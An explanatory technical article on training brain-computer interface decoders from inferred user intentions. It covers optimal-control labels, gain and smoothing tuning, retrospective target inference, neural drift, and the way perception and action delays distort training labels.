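Merel and colleagues replaced the rotation with *optimal control*, which computes the movements that minimise a stated cost. Their simulated macaque arm had 26 joint angles, from the shoulder to the fingertips, and the task was to reach a wand and touch it with two fingers. At first, the cost grew with the distance between the wrist and the wand, as if a spring connected them. Once the wrist was close, new springs pulled the thumb and middle finger towards two points on the wand. At every time step, a program used the arm's current position to compute a small change in each angle, and those changes were the labels.

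The decoder read 75 simulated neurons and improved within a few dozen reaches. In four examples, a decoder trained on a couple of reaches moved the arm slowly and sometimes in the wrong direction, while one trained on about thirty got the arm to the wand every time.

Control of the shoulder and elbow improved first, while joints near the fingertips took much longer, because the decoder collected its own training data. Almost every reach uses the shoulder, so the dataset quickly fills with informative examples of shoulder movement, whereas few reaches depend on the last joint of the thumb. The resulting data suit this task, but the decoder would be poorly trained to control the fingers if the user later wanted to play the piano.

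These results provide little evidence about whether the oracle matches a real user's intentions, because Merel and colleagues generated the neural activity from the oracle itself. At each step, the simulation multiplied the oracle's movement by a random matrix that determined how each neuron responded, then added noise. Training used the same movement as the label. The experiments therefore test how efficiently the decoder learns when the label exactly matches what the simulated user intended.

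### What happens when the guess is wrong

Merel and colleagues also altered the oracle's movement before generating the neural activity, but left the labels unchanged. As a result, the simulated user's intended movement differed from the labelled one.

The decoder can undo a fixed rotation in the user's intention. Suppose the user always aims 30° to the left of the target. The neurons fire as they do for a movement 30° to the left, but the label points at the target, so the decoder learns to turn that activity into movement toward the target. The training data would look the same if the user aimed correctly but had neurons that preferred slightly different directions, and the decoder has to learn those preferences in any case. The cursor then goes to the target, always moving 30° away from where the user aims. Merel and colleagues considered such a user unrealistic, since somebody who wanted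 to reach the target would not keep aiming beside it.

Control worsened only gradually as random noise in the intention increased. This held up to the largest noise tested, which was a randomly directed movement as large as the intended one.

Errors that vary with the situation are more plausible. The preprint only mentioned them, but the paper published in 2016 includes a test. The simulated user approached the target along an arc, aiming up to 45° away from it at long range and straight at it at close range. The decoder could not fully correct for this because it had no information about the target's distance, so it learned a compromise that corrected too little far from the target and too much near it. Performance was almost unaffected by small arcs and noticeably worse at 45°, though the user could still do the task.

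The earlier arithmetic for re-aiming policies helps explain this tolerance. If the decoder applied a compromise correction of 20°, the remaining error would be 25° at points far from the target and 20° at points close to it. In two dimensions, even a constant error of 25° lengthens the path by only about 10%.

The formula for noisy input gives a rough estimate of what would happen if a user stopped trying, which none of these tests covers. In the ten-neuron case, a fitted decoder responds with 91% of the intended strength. That falls to about 88% if the user's mind wanders for 30% of the recording and the neurons then carry only noise, and to about 64% if the user instead spends that 30% steering towards other places, in directions unrelated to the target. The second kind of lapse is much worse because the neurons are then sending strong signals with the wrong labels. In both cases the decoder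 becomes weaker but not biased in any direction, so engineers could compensate by scaling up its output.

If an oracle stays wrong despite careful design, Merel and colleagues also suggest combining its labels with a reward for each target the user reaches.

### Does a better guess give a better decoder?

ReFIT's labels borrow their speed from the decoder that they are meant to improve. Shanechi, Orsborn and Carmena (2016), in *Robust Brain-Machine Interface Design Using Optimal Feedback Control Modeling*, objected that this speed may be inaccurate while the decoder is still learning. They used optimal control to infer both the speed and the direction. Their model assumes that the user chooses commands to minimise the sum, over all future time steps, of

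(distance to target)² + w₁ × (speed)² + w₂ × (size of command)².

The speed term rewards stopping at the target, and the command term discourages large commands. In the solution, the command is proportional to the difference between the current state and the desired one, which is "at the target with zero velocity". Since velocity is part of the state, this rule slows the cursor before it arrives, so the labels include braking, which ReFIT's labels lack. Shanechi and colleagues set the weights so that the model's movements resembled the monkey's natural ones. In experiments with one monkey, these labels produced a better decoder than rotated velocities did.

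Evidence from people suggests that the choice of label matters less than this result implies. *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model* (Willett, Young and colleagues, 2019) summarises a study the same researchers published the year before, which compared several methods of estimating intention. According to that summary, the methods gave essentially identical decoders that differed only in *gain* and *smoothing*. Gain is how fast the cursor moves for a given command, and smoothing is how much of the previous velocity the decoder carries over into the next one. The methods performed very differently in a simple comparison, but the differences virtually disappeared once the researchers equalised gain and smoothing.

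The usual guesses all place the intended movement roughly on the line from the cursor to the target, and they differ mainly in its length and how it changes near the target. The directions of the labels largely determine how the decoder should weight each neuron, while their lengths affect the gain. The advantage that Shanechi and colleagues found could therefore be real and still come mostly from a better speed setting. Part of ReFIT's original improvement, which was largely in stopping, may likewise have come from changes in gain and smoothing that engineers could have made by hand.

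### Why a good fit can steer badly

A decoder's gain and smoothing can be written as

new velocity = α × old velocity + (1 − α) × β × command,

where β is now the gain and α the smoothing. With α = 0.95 and a time step of 20 milliseconds, the cursor needs a little over a quarter of a second to complete half of any change in velocity. More smoothing filters out more noise but makes the cursor slower to respond, and more gain gets it to the target sooner but makes it harder to stop there.

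Standard training sets the decoder's gain and smoothing as a by-product of fitting the labels, without accounting for how large the targets are or how long the user must hold still. Willett and colleagues showed the effect with a simulated user and ReFIT training. With small targets, the gain was too high and the smoothing too low, and the cursor circled the target. The errors were reversed with large targets, and the cursor was needlessly slow.

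Five more rounds of recalibration did not help. The gain kept falling and the smoothing kept rising, with no sign of settling at the best values. *Intention estimation in brain-machine interfaces* likewise found that retraining made decoded velocities slower.

A simplified calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose retraining by squared error could change only the decoder's gain, which sets its overall speed. Each label has the same length as the decoded velocity but differs in direction by the decoder's angular error, θ. The best new gain is then the old gain multiplied by the average of cos θ, with faster movements counting for more. This average is below 1 whenever the decoder makes directional errors. If the errors are typically 30°, each round multiplies the gain by 0.87, and after five rounds less than half of it is left. The zero labels used inside the target reduce the gain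 further. However, Willett and colleagues saw similar results when they used the full vector from cursor to target as the label, so taking the label's speed from the decoder is probably not the whole explanation.

Engineers fit a decoder to recorded movements, but a user reacts to what the decoder does, so the decoder that best predicts the recordings may not give the best control. Willett and colleagues cite an experiment on how long a decoder should count neural activity before each update. Intervals of 150 milliseconds gave the best predictions on recorded data, but intervals of 20 milliseconds gave the best control, presumably because users could correct errors sooner. A decoder that predicts poorly can also give good control if its errors are consistent, because users learn to compensate for them.

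### Choosing the settings by simulation

Engineers usually find good values of gain and smoothing by trial and error with the user, which takes time and limits how many settings they can try. Willett and colleagues built a simulated user to do the trying instead. It works in a loop:

1. The simulated user sees where the cursor was a moment ago and estimates where it is now.
2. It issues a command with two parts, a push towards the target that depends on the distance and a brake that depends on the cursor's speed.
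3. The simulation adds noise that resembles the real decoder's errors.
4. It applies the chosen gain and smoothing, moves the cursor, and returns to step 1.

The researchers fitted this model to data from three participants in a clinical trial of implanted electrodes. For each session, they fitted it to a single block of four to five minutes, recorded at one setting of gain and smoothing, then predicted performance at the other settings. The data covered 134 blocks. The predictions accounted for more than 70% of the variance in each of four measures: total time, time to first touch the target, extra time to settle on it, and straightness of the path.

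Searching thousands of settings with the fitted model takes a couple of minutes. The recommended settings have lower gain and more smoothing when the decoder is noisy, when the user sees the cursor's movements late, or when the targets are small.

It can also be used to choose features of the task itself, such as how long the user must rest the cursor on a key to select it. On a simulated keyboard with 36 keys, the model transmitted the most information per second with a resting time of one second, and 93% of selections were correct. To get above 99%, the user would have to rest on each key for 1.6 seconds and type more slowly. The best setting therefore depends on whether the developer values speed or accuracy more, even for the same user and the same labels.

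Linear decoders, which output a weighted sum of neural activity, produce some noise even when the user is trying to stop. Turning down the gain makes stopping easier but slows every long movement. The researchers also used the simulation to find a curve that leaves low speeds low and amplifies high ones. Two participants tested curves of this kind, and both reached their targets sooner than with an already tuned linear decoder, without losing precision when they stopped.

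In this approach, the imitation labels determine which direction each pattern of neural activity means, and a prediction of how quickly the user will reach the target determines the speed and smoothness. The prediction depends on the simulated user being realistic. Willett and colleagues had to refit the model for every session because noise levels varied considerably from day to day. Each fit, like each round of ReFIT, used movements towards targets that the researchers knew because they had chosen them.

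## Can the intended target be inferred from what the person did next?

ReFIT needs a known target, but someone writing an email may be aiming at any key, link or menu, and only they know which. The usual solution is to interrupt them for a calibration task with displayed targets. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed a man with paralysis who used an implanted interface at home for more than 3,800 hours. Even with the newest decoder, he spent about nine minutes a day calibrating his cursor.

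The cause is signal drift. Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, using 73 sessions from one participant, T5, over five years. A neuron's baseline firing rate can shift, which adds a constant push to the cursor. Its *preferred direction*, the direction of movement for which it fires most, can also change. After one to two weeks, the push was typically 79% as strong as the user's maximum effort, which makes control almost impossible. The typical angle between the weights of two separately fitted decoders rose from 41° within a session to 71°.

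Decoders can drift because electrodes move, hardware degrades and neurons change. In *Decoder Drift*, Kozai (2026) uses sixteen weeks of recordings from visual cortex to propose another cause: inhibitory neurons near the electrode stop working properly, and the surrounding circuit gradually loses its timing.

Engineers can remove a constant push on the cursor without knowing the target, for example by subtracting a running average of the cursor's velocity. Changes in neurons' preferred directions are harder to correct because the decoder needs new examples of neural activity paired with intended movements.

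### Relabelling a movement after the selection

Jarosiewicz, Sarma and colleagues (2015), in *Virtual typing by people with tetraplegia using a self-calibrating intracortical brain-computer interface*, took these examples from ordinary typing. Their method, *retrospective target inference* (RTI), waits until the user selects something and then assumes that the user had been aiming at it all along:

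1. The system records the cursor's position and the neural activity while the user types.
2. When the user selects a key, the system takes the five seconds before the selection.
3. It keeps only the moments when the cursor was getting closer to that key, and drops those very near the key or just before the selection.
4. It labels each remaining moment with the direction from the cursor to the key.
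5. It refits the decoder to the latest 20 minutes to an hour of typing.

The oracle's rule is still "head for the target", but the target is now a guess too.

Four people with tetraplegia tried the method in 19 sessions. They typed 12.0 correct characters a minute with RTI decoders and 11.4 with decoders calibrated on displayed targets, a difference that could be due to chance. One of them then typed in six sessions over 42 days without another calibration task and maintained her speed. The series ended when the separate click decoder became unreliable. RTI can also supply labels for clicks. In *Retrospectively supervised click decoder calibration for self-calibrating point-and-click brain–computer interfaces*, another participant typed freely in 11 sessions over 29 days.

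It is less clear how much of this stability came from the relabelling, because the system also corrected baseline shifts. When Jarosiewicz and colleagues turned off all the corrections, typing slowed markedly within one to two hours. In one such session they then restored only the baseline corrections, and the participant could type again. The original decoder, by then about an hour old, worked as well as one refitted by RTI. Baseline correction may therefore account for most of the stability over an hour or two. Relabelling should matter more over days, as preferred directions change.

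### Inferring the target at every moment

RTI learns nothing when a user hovers over a menu without selecting anything. It also ignores the evidence in the cursor's path, although a cursor that moves steadily towards one corner suggests a target there. Wilson and colleagues used this evidence in a method called PRI-T, short for "probabilistic retrospective inference of targets". It relies on a *hidden Markov model*, which describes something unobserved that changes over time and affects what can be observed. Here the target is hidden, while the cursor's position and decoded velocity are observed. The method works as follows:

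1. It divides the screen into a 20 × 20 grid and treats each of the 400 squares as a possible target, all equally likely at the start.
2. It assumes that every 20 milliseconds the target stays where it is with probability 0.999, and otherwise jumps to any other square with equal probability.
3. For each possible target, it measures the angle θ between the decoded velocity and the direct line to that target. Angles have a probability proportional to exp(κ cos θ), which is highest when the cursor heads straight for the target. The number κ reflects the decoder's accuracy. It shrinks near the target, where a small change in position can change the angle a lot.
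4. A search procedure, the Viterbi algorithm, finds the most likely sequence of targets for the whole recording.
5. A separate calculation gives the probability of every target at every moment. The square of the highest probability becomes that moment's weight.
6. The method fits a new decoder by squared error. Each label is the vector from the cursor to the inferred target, and each error counts in proportion to its weight.

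Suppose there are only two possible targets, one far to the right of the cursor and one far above it, and κ is 1. A velocity at an angle a above the horizontal then favours the right-hand target by a factor of exp(cos a − sin a). Four noisy velocities give the following results, ignoring the small chance of a jump:

| Decoded direction | Factor in favour of "right" | Probability of "right" so far |
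|---|---|---|
| 20° | 1.82 | 65% |
| 60° | 0.69 | 56% |
| 10° | 2.25 | 74% |
| −30° | 3.92 | 92% |

On its own, the second velocity favours the upper target. But visiting the upper target for one step takes two jumps, each about a thousand times less likely than staying put, so the most likely sequence is "right" throughout. Because the calculation uses both earlier and later evidence, all four moments end up with a probability of about 92% and a weight of about 0.84. The second label therefore points right, although the cursor was heading steeply upwards. The new decoder learns from such disagreements between label and output.

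If the user switches to the upper target, seven velocities pointing straight up, or 0.14 seconds of movement, are enough to justify inferring a jump, since e⁷ is about 1,100. With 400 possible targets, a jump to any particular one is less likely, so inferring it takes 13 velocities, or 0.26 seconds.

### Two simulated months and one real one

Wilson and colleagues first trained decoders on one of T5's sessions and recalibrated them on recordings from a later one. Where the sessions were reasonably similar, PRI-T typically scored about 90% as well as recalibration with known targets. PRI-T and two methods that align neural data from different days all failed when the neurons' tuning had changed too much. These failures suggested that it would be better to recalibrate in small steps than in one large one.

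They tested the idea by simulating two months of cursor use, with a drift rate based on T5's recordings. The cosine of the angle between old and new tuning fell by 9% a day, which works out at about 25° after one day and 75° after two weeks. In this simulation an unchanged decoder still moves the cursor in the right direction on average, but after two weeks it responds to only about a quarter of the intended signal, with as much noise as before. The researchers optimised every decoder's gain daily, so the differences below come from the decoders' weights:

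| Recalibration | Average time to reach a target on day 60 |
|---|---|
| Gain only | 9.6 s |
| PRI-T in one step from day 0 | 7.9 s |
| RTI every day | 1.8 s |
| PRI-T every day | 1.5 s |
| Known targets every day | 1.5 s |

The simulated drift was deliberately steady from day to day. Real drift may come in bursts, and someone who does not use the interface for two weeks encounters all of that period's drift at once.

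T5 then steered with PRI-T decoders over 28 days. After initial training with known targets, the system refitted the decoder after each four-minute block without using the targets' positions. T5 consistently reached targets faster with these decoders than with the original one or with one that relied on aligned neural data. With the original decoder, he took 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 but only 3.6 on day 28. This suggests that his neural activity had drifted part of the way back, which made day 14 a harder test than day 28. Each day also included 30 seconds of rest to reset the baselines, so some interruption remained.

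The evidence for everyday use comes from recordings of a second participant, T11, who wrote emails, browsed the web and read e-books. The researchers trained decoders on this activity and scored them on separate tasks with known targets. PRI-T generally did better than RTI with less than 20 minutes of data. With more data, it came closer to decoders trained on known targets but still did worse. T11 never used these decoders, so the test doesn't measure how he would have adapted to them.

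Two settings also worked differently for T11. Weighting moments by confidence had helped with T5's recordings but made T11's decoders worse. This may be partly because the model treats successive velocities as independent evidence, so it becomes too confident if they share the same error. T11's decoders improved greatly when the length of each label was set from the decoded speed, as in ReFIT. PRI-T assigns a target even when the person is reading, and this change makes the labels shorter while the cursor is barely moving.

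### Why aligning the neural data accumulates error

The main alternative, which does not infer targets, assumes that the neural activity keeps the same overall structure while its orientation changes. It looks for the rotation that best maps today's activity onto the activity from a reference day. The old decoder can then read the rotated data.

The activity may not reveal the right rotation. If a user moves equally often in all directions, the data points can form a roughly circular cloud, which looks the same at any rotation. Only neurons that have stayed stable can show which rotation is correct, and their number falls with time. Wilson and colleagues therefore aligned each simulated day with the previous one and combined the rotations. This worked much better than aligning day 60 directly with day 0, but average target times were still about twice those with known targets, and in some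 runs the cursor was uncontrollable.

Combining the rotations also combines their errors. If each daily estimate were off by an independent 3°, the total error after 60 days would typically be 3° × √60, or about 23°. The next day's neural data doesn't reveal this accumulated error.

Target inference has an outside reference because the user can see the screen. When the cursor veers off, the user steers it back, so its final position provides information about the target that no single velocity does. The researchers tested this by letting repeated alignment build up an error of at least 70° between the decoder's weights and the neurons' tuning. Five more days of alignment left the error unchanged in the best case, while five days of RTI or PRI-T greatly reduced it.

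This also explains why PRI-T failed on widely separated recordings but not in daily use. In a recording, the user was correcting whichever decoder was running at the time. An old decoder run on that recording afterwards makes errors that the user never reacted to.

### When the cursor hardly reaches anything

Target inference needs a decoder that already works well enough for its output to carry some information about the intended target. Jarosiewicz and colleagues simulated 80 neurons and randomly changed the preferred directions of some or all of them. RTI restored control in all 20 runs when half the neurons changed, in 17 when three quarters did, and in only two when all of them did. In those two runs, the cursor happened to reach four targets, which gave RTI enough correct labels to improve the decoder, and the cursor then reached more targets. PRI-T works better when the signal is weak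 because it can learn from movements that never end in a selection.

Some restricted tasks can start without a working decoder. Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, inferred the decoder and the target together, using the brain's responses to errors and the limited number of places on a grid. Eight users had usable control from the beginning. Grizou, De la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo (2025), in *Self-Calibrating BCIs*, recovered a face that a person had in mind from brain responses to other faces, again without labels. Neither result shows that the approach would work for free movement across a screen.

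### Learning from labels the decoder helped to produce

Training a model on labels derived from its own output is called *self-training*, and it can leave the model unchanged. If each label were the decoded velocity, the old decoder would already fit the data perfectly. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved an equivalent result for classifiers with no limit on the size of their weights. With a limit, self-training can follow gradual change in the data. They trained a classifier on school portraits from 1905–1935, and it identified the sitter's recorded gender in 75% of portraits from 1969–1973. Self-training directly on the later portraits raised this to 77%, and self-training through the intervening years in order raised it to 84%.

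Small steps do not guarantee a low error. Kumar and colleagues also constructed cases in which the error at least doubles every two steps, even with unlimited data. Labels can improve a decoder only if they add information that its output lacks. PRI-T adds the assumption that people usually keep the same target for a while.

When the user is writing text, a language model can help infer the intended target by favouring likely sentences. In *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Fan, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), participant T5 copied sentences by attempting to write them by hand. A language model corrected the decoded text, and the corrected text became the label for retraining the decoder. Word accuracy stayed near 94% over 403 days. In a later analysis of the recordings, the decoder retrained on corrected text got 4.8% of characters wrong before any language-model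 correction, compared with 19.2% when the labels came from uncorrected text. The remaining risk is that the decoder produces a fluent sentence the user did not mean, which the language model is unlikely to correct.

A label can be wrong even when its confidence score is high. *CFSPMNet* (2026), a method for decoding imagined movements in stroke patients, accepts a label only if it scores high and is consistent with separate features of the patient's brain signals.

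### Wrong selections and changes of mind

RTI treats every selection as intended. Suppose a user selects a key 2 cm to the side of the intended one. When the cursor is 10 cm away, the labelled direction is wrong by only 11°, but at 2 cm it is wrong by 45°, so dropping the moments near the key removes the worst labels. Occasional slips in different directions will largely average out. But if the decoder always pushes the cursor to the left, the wrong selections will also lie to the left, and the labels will make that push look partly correct.

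RTI's filter can add to this problem. It keeps moments when the cursor approached the selected key, including those when noise happened to push it the right way. Such moments make the old decoder's weights look better than they are.

A change of mind causes a different error. If a user heads for one key for three seconds and then spends two seconds reaching another, RTI may label all five seconds with the second key. The filter removes only the moments when the cursor was moving away from the second key. PRI-T can infer a switch between the two targets if the user pursued each for long enough.

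A user's later actions can reveal wrong labels. Jarosiewicz and colleagues counted deleted selections as unintended when they scored typing speed, and a system could also leave such selections out of training. The home user studied by Card and colleagues rated each sentence from his speech decoder, and the system retrained on those he confirmed as correct. He estimated that he pressed the wrong rating less than 1% of the time. Rating sentences takes extra effort, and those marked as wrong are not used for retraining.

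Brain activity may eventually provide the same information without a button press. *When a brain interface should undo a command* (BCI, Decoded, 2026) describes an experiment by Weger and colleagues in which a second decoder detected unwanted lane changes in a racing game and reversed them. The recordings came from ten people with epilepsy, two of whom played with the corrections switched on. False alarms are a serious problem when most commands are right. Suppose 5 of 100 selections are wrong, and a detector flags four of those along with 10% of the correct ones. Undoing every flagged selection would reverse more than twice as many correct selections as wrong ones. Removing the flagged selections from the training data instead would reduce the share of wrong labels from 5% to about 1%, while discarding roughly a tenth of the correct ones.

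## How do delays in seeing and acting distort a person's commands?

People take time to see, decide and move, so a recording pairs each response with what the camera shows at that moment, rather than with what prompted it.

A driver travelling at 30 m/s who takes half a second to brake for a hazard covers 15 m before braking. If a camera records 10 frames a second, five frames show the hazard while the expert signal is still "carry on". The driver did not intend to carry on, so this is an intention mismatch, and a policy that copies it will brake late too. A car that brakes at 7.5 m/s² needs 60 m to stop from that speed. If a hazard appears 70 m ahead, a car that brakes at once stops with 10 m to spare, while one that brakes half a second later hits the hazard at almost 9 m/s.

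Late labels can also contradict correct ones. Suppose half of all hazards first appear 60 m ahead and the other half 45 m ahead. In the first case, the driver starts braking when the hazard is 45 m away. In the second, the hazard has only just appeared at that distance, and the label is still "carry on". A policy that sees one frame at a time cannot tell the two cases apart, so training with squared error makes it brake at half pressure. A policy that also sees earlier frames can tell them apart, but it learns the driver's half-second delay.

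### Shifting the labels

A simple repair is to pair each frame with the action recorded half a second later. Frame 1 gets the action from frame 6, frame 2 the action from frame 7, and so on. The last five frames are removed because they have no action recorded half a second later. This changes all five wrong labels in the example to "brake".

This works exactly only if the driver always takes half a second. If reaction times vary, a fixed shift leaves errors on both sides:

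| Driver's reaction time | Result of shifting every label by 0.5 s |
|---|---|
| 0.3 s | Two frames from before the hazard appears say "brake" |
| 0.5 s | Every label is right |
| 0.7 s | Two frames that show the hazard still say "carry on" |

Nothing in the two early frames explains the braking, so the policy may learn a false cause, such as a road sign that happened to be in view. Engineers can avoid this by shifting the labels by only the shortest reaction time in the data, though some will still be late. If they can detect when each hazard first appears in the video, they can measure the driver's delay for each event and shift its labels by that amount.

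Shifting the labels earlier also assumes the driver was reacting to something sudden. But a driver can see a bend coming and turn the wheel just as the car reaches it. Those labels have no delay to correct, so moving them half a second earlier would make the policy turn 15 m too soon.

The robot also adds a delay. Suppose it needs 0.2 seconds to process an image and move the controls. At the bend, unshifted labels would make it steer 6 m late, so the right shift is 0.2 seconds. For a sudden hazard, the right shift is still 0.5 seconds, so no single shift suits both situations. A shift of 0.7 seconds would train the policy to brake for something not yet visible, so the robot can't avoid travelling 6 m before its brakes respond. If the robot's delay also varies, the policy can predict a short sequence of future actions, and the robot can carry out the one that matches the delay it measures.

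### Steering by an outdated picture

In continuous control, a person keeps correcting a movement while watching its effects. Suppose a cursor moves at 20 cm/s and the user sees it 100 milliseconds late. The cursor they see is 2 cm behind the real one, so if the real cursor is 1 cm past the target, it still appears to be 1 cm short. A user who trusts the display pushes forwards, but an oracle that uses the real position labels their intended direction as backwards, which is wrong by 180°.

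A user who steered by delayed feedback would have trouble stopping. In *Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions*, a review of movement disorders, Cabaraux, Gandini and colleagues (2020) describe how a controller that relies on such feedback keeps pushing after the hand has reached the target. It then pulls back too far for the same reason, and the hand swings back and forth.

How much a delay distorts commands depends on how strongly the person responds. Suppose the cursor's speed is always k times the distance to the target that the user sees, and the delay is τ. Starting from rest, the cursor never overshoots if kτ is below about 0.37. Between 0.37 and about 1.57 it overshoots and then settles, and above 1.57 the swings keep growing. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, a user 10 cm from the target can set off at up to 37 cm/s without overshooting. With 300 milliseconds, the limit is 12 cm/s.

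Healthy people make fast movements without such swings. The usual explanation is that the brain has an *internal model*, which predicts where the hand is now from its last seen or felt position and the commands sent since. Cabaraux and colleagues argue that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, makes these predictions. When patients with cerebellar damage try to touch their nose, the finger may overshoot, hit the cheek and swing a few times before it arrives.

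### Do users of a decoder compensate for the delay?

The right label depends on whether the user aims from the cursor position they see or the one they predict. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, tested this with two rhesus monkeys that steered a cursor to 16 targets using activity in the motor cortex. Both were skilled, with success rates near 100% and average movement times under a second.

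The researchers first measured the visual delay, which is the time between a target appearing and the monkey's commands starting to point towards it. The delay was 100 milliseconds in one monkey and 133 in the other.

They then calculated how far each command would have missed the target if it had started from the cursor's position at various earlier and later times. The errors were smallest for positions close to the current one. If the monkeys had aimed from what they saw, the errors would have been smallest for positions 100 or 133 milliseconds old. The monkeys were therefore compensating for the delay, even though they controlled the cursor through a decoder rather than with an arm.

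Correcting labels for the visual delay can add an error. Suppose the cursor has just passed the target by 1 cm and the user, who has predicted this, is already pushing back. If engineers calculate the label from the delayed position, it will be "push forwards".

Golub and colleagues did not test how such an unnecessary correction would affect a decoder, but their results suggest that the effect would often be small. Several models of the monkeys' aiming predicted new trials about equally well with and without compensation for the delay. When a cursor moves fairly straight towards a target, the direction to the target is nearly the same from its current and earlier positions. The difference between these positions matters when the cursor moves sideways or passes the target.

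Engineers could run the same test on a new user before deciding whether to correct the labels. They should not rely on the user to notice a delay. In *Investigation of Delayed Response during Real-Time Cursor Control Using Electroencephalography*, most participants were unsure whether there was a delay of 40 to 100 milliseconds, although performance was worse with longer delays.

### When the user's internal model is wrong

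A prediction is only as good as the model behind it. Golub and colleagues therefore asked what each monkey seemed to expect its neural activity to do to the cursor. Their method assumes that the monkey does the following at every 33-millisecond time step:

1. It starts from the latest cursor position and velocity it has seen.
2. It uses its internal model to predict how its commands since then have moved the cursor.
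3. It issues a new command that, according to the same model, will send the cursor straight from the predicted position to the target.

The researchers fitted the internal model that made the recorded activity most consistent with these steps, then tested it on trials they had left out. For those trials, they calculated movements from the neural activity and visual feedback, without using the target's position. These movements pointed much closer to the target than the real cursor's did. The mismatch between the monkeys' internal models and the actual decoder explained about 65% of the cursor's errors in direction (70% in one monkey and 59% in the other).

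Even on trials where the cursor wandered, the neural activity usually pointed straight at the target according to the monkey's own model, so a wandering cursor is poor evidence that the user has lost interest. Engineers who discard such trials may lose the examples that best show where the decoder is wrong.

The same mismatch can produce a straight path on one trial and a wandering one on another, because a decoder combines many neurons into a few numbers. Suppose the decoder calculates speed as a + b, where a and b are the activity of two neurons, while the user expects 1.5a + 0.5b. If a and b are both 2, the speed is 4, as the user expects. If a is 4 and b is 0, the speed is still 4, but the user expects 6.

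Golub and colleagues checked whether the method would find a mismatch in any data. When they shuffled the neural activity in a way that left every cursor movement unchanged, the fitted models no longer explained the errors. Simulated monkeys with correct internal models and realistic neural noise did not reproduce the result either.

The mismatch also made the cursor move too fast when the monkeys intended to move slowly, and too slowly when they intended to move quickly. This may be one reason users of these interfaces find it hard to stop, a problem that engineers have mostly tried to fix by adjusting the decoder's settings.

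Internal models can change with experience. In one monkey, the researchers altered how some or all of the neurons moved the cursor. Over the next few hundred trials, the monkey's internal model moved towards the new decoder but did not fully match it. Under the ordinary decoder the model hardly changed, perhaps because the monkey already controlled the cursor well enough to have little reason to improve. Golub and colleagues suggest using the inferred model as the decoder, so that the cursor does what the user expects, but they did not test this.

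### Decoding what the user will want next

A user's predictions can compensate for seeing the cursor late, but they cannot make a slow machine respond sooner. They also cannot account for the decoder's random errors, which the user discovers only when they appear on the screen. Engineers can reduce the machine's delay by training the decoder to predict the movement the user will want a moment later.

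Willett, Suminski and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Brain–Machine Interface Performance by Decoding Intended Future Movements*, did this by shifting the labels. A monkey held its arm still and watched a cursor move between targets. The researchers paired each second of neural activity with the cursor's position at a chosen time after that second, and fitted a decoder to these pairs. The decoder can predict future movement because motor cortex activity typically starts 75 to 100 milliseconds before the arm moves. In recordings from two monkeys, accuracy stayed fairly steady for predictions up to 200 milliseconds ahead and then fell quickly.

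One of the monkeys then used these decoders to steer a simulated arm, which it saw as a cursor. The arm's slow response and the smoothing of its movements added a delay of 200 milliseconds, on top of about 80 from the equipment. Predicting 200 milliseconds ahead gave the following improvements:

| Measure | Average without prediction | Reduction with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a target | 1.47 s | 0.37 s |
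| Path length, relative to a straight line | 3.05 | 0.56 |
| Reversals of direction | 5.4 | 1.45 |

Predicting 0.2 seconds ahead saved the monkey more than 0.2 seconds. An earlier response brings forward the start of the movement and probably every later correction too. In a separate experiment, each extra 100 milliseconds of delay added about 186 milliseconds to a reach, which fits this explanation.

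Predicting more than 200 milliseconds ahead did not help. Performance was about the same at 300 milliseconds, and at 500 the paths were clearly less straight and smooth. The decoder's growing errors probably cancelled out the benefit of a faster response.

The gain in straightness is harder to interpret than the gain in speed. The researchers measured each reach from when the monkey hit the previous target, so the path included any drifting before the monkey reacted to the new one. Prediction may have shortened this drifting without making the rest of the movement straighter. The decoder also predicted position, whereas many others predict velocity, which changes faster and may be harder to forecast. Prediction still cannot make a machine with a fixed delay react sooner to a completely new intention, although it lets the machine catch up afterwards.

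Engineers need to judge such decoders in live use. In *An Improved Unscented Kalman Filter Based Decoder for Cortical Brain-Machine Interfaces*, Li, Li and Li (2016) used a prediction 100 milliseconds ahead to move the cursor when monkeys were in control. They turned this off when scoring the decoder on recorded hand movements, because the deliberate lead would have counted as an error. In live use, the monkeys finished tasks in 1.56 seconds on average with the new decoder and 2.05 seconds with the team's older one. But the new decoder included several other changes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from prediction.

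### A command that points away from the target

Delay also changes which commands make sense. Willett and colleagues later built a simulated user to tune decoders, and it both pushes and brakes the cursor based on its estimate of where the cursor is now.

Suppose the push is 3 times the distance to the target and the brake is 0.5 times the speed. If the cursor is moving toward the target at 20 cm/s, the total command is 30 − 10 = 20 at a distance of 10 cm and 6 − 10 = −4 at 2 cm. At 2 cm, then, the user is pushing away from the target before the cursor has reached it. This is how the user avoids overshooting, but a rule that always points at the target labels it as a mistake.

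### Inferring the physics a user believes in

People can also issue the wrong commands because they misunderstand the machine. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume that such a person acts sensibly given mistaken beliefs about the machine's *dynamics*, the rules that determine how each action changes the state. If engineers can work out those beliefs, they can work out what the person was trying to do.

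Their method assumes that a user in state s chooses action a with probability

exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′),

where the sum covers all available actions and Q is how good the user expects an action to be. If two actions have Q values of 2 and 1, the user chooses the better one 73% of the time. Q itself depends on the believed dynamics:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [R + γV(s′)].

In this equation, s′ is the state that the user expects to follow, R is the immediate reward, V is the value of continuing from s′, and γ determines how much later rewards count. Most methods for inferring goals assume that the user knows the true dynamics and look for rewards that explain the user's actions. Reddy and colleagues instead start with tasks whose rewards they know and look for the dynamics that the user believes in. They fit these dynamics and the Q values together so that the recorded actions are likely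 and the second equation roughly holds.

Recordings of a single task are not enough to show what a user believes each button does. If the user always heads for the same target, they might believe that every button leads there. Recordings with several targets rule out this explanation. Another safeguard is to assume that the user expects only outcomes that some real action could produce, as when somebody confuses two buttons.

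The system can then use the inferred beliefs to help the user with a new task, even without knowing the goal. When the user acts, the system calculates the state they expect next and carries out the real action that comes closest to producing it. Engineers could relabel a recording in the same way before training a policy on it.

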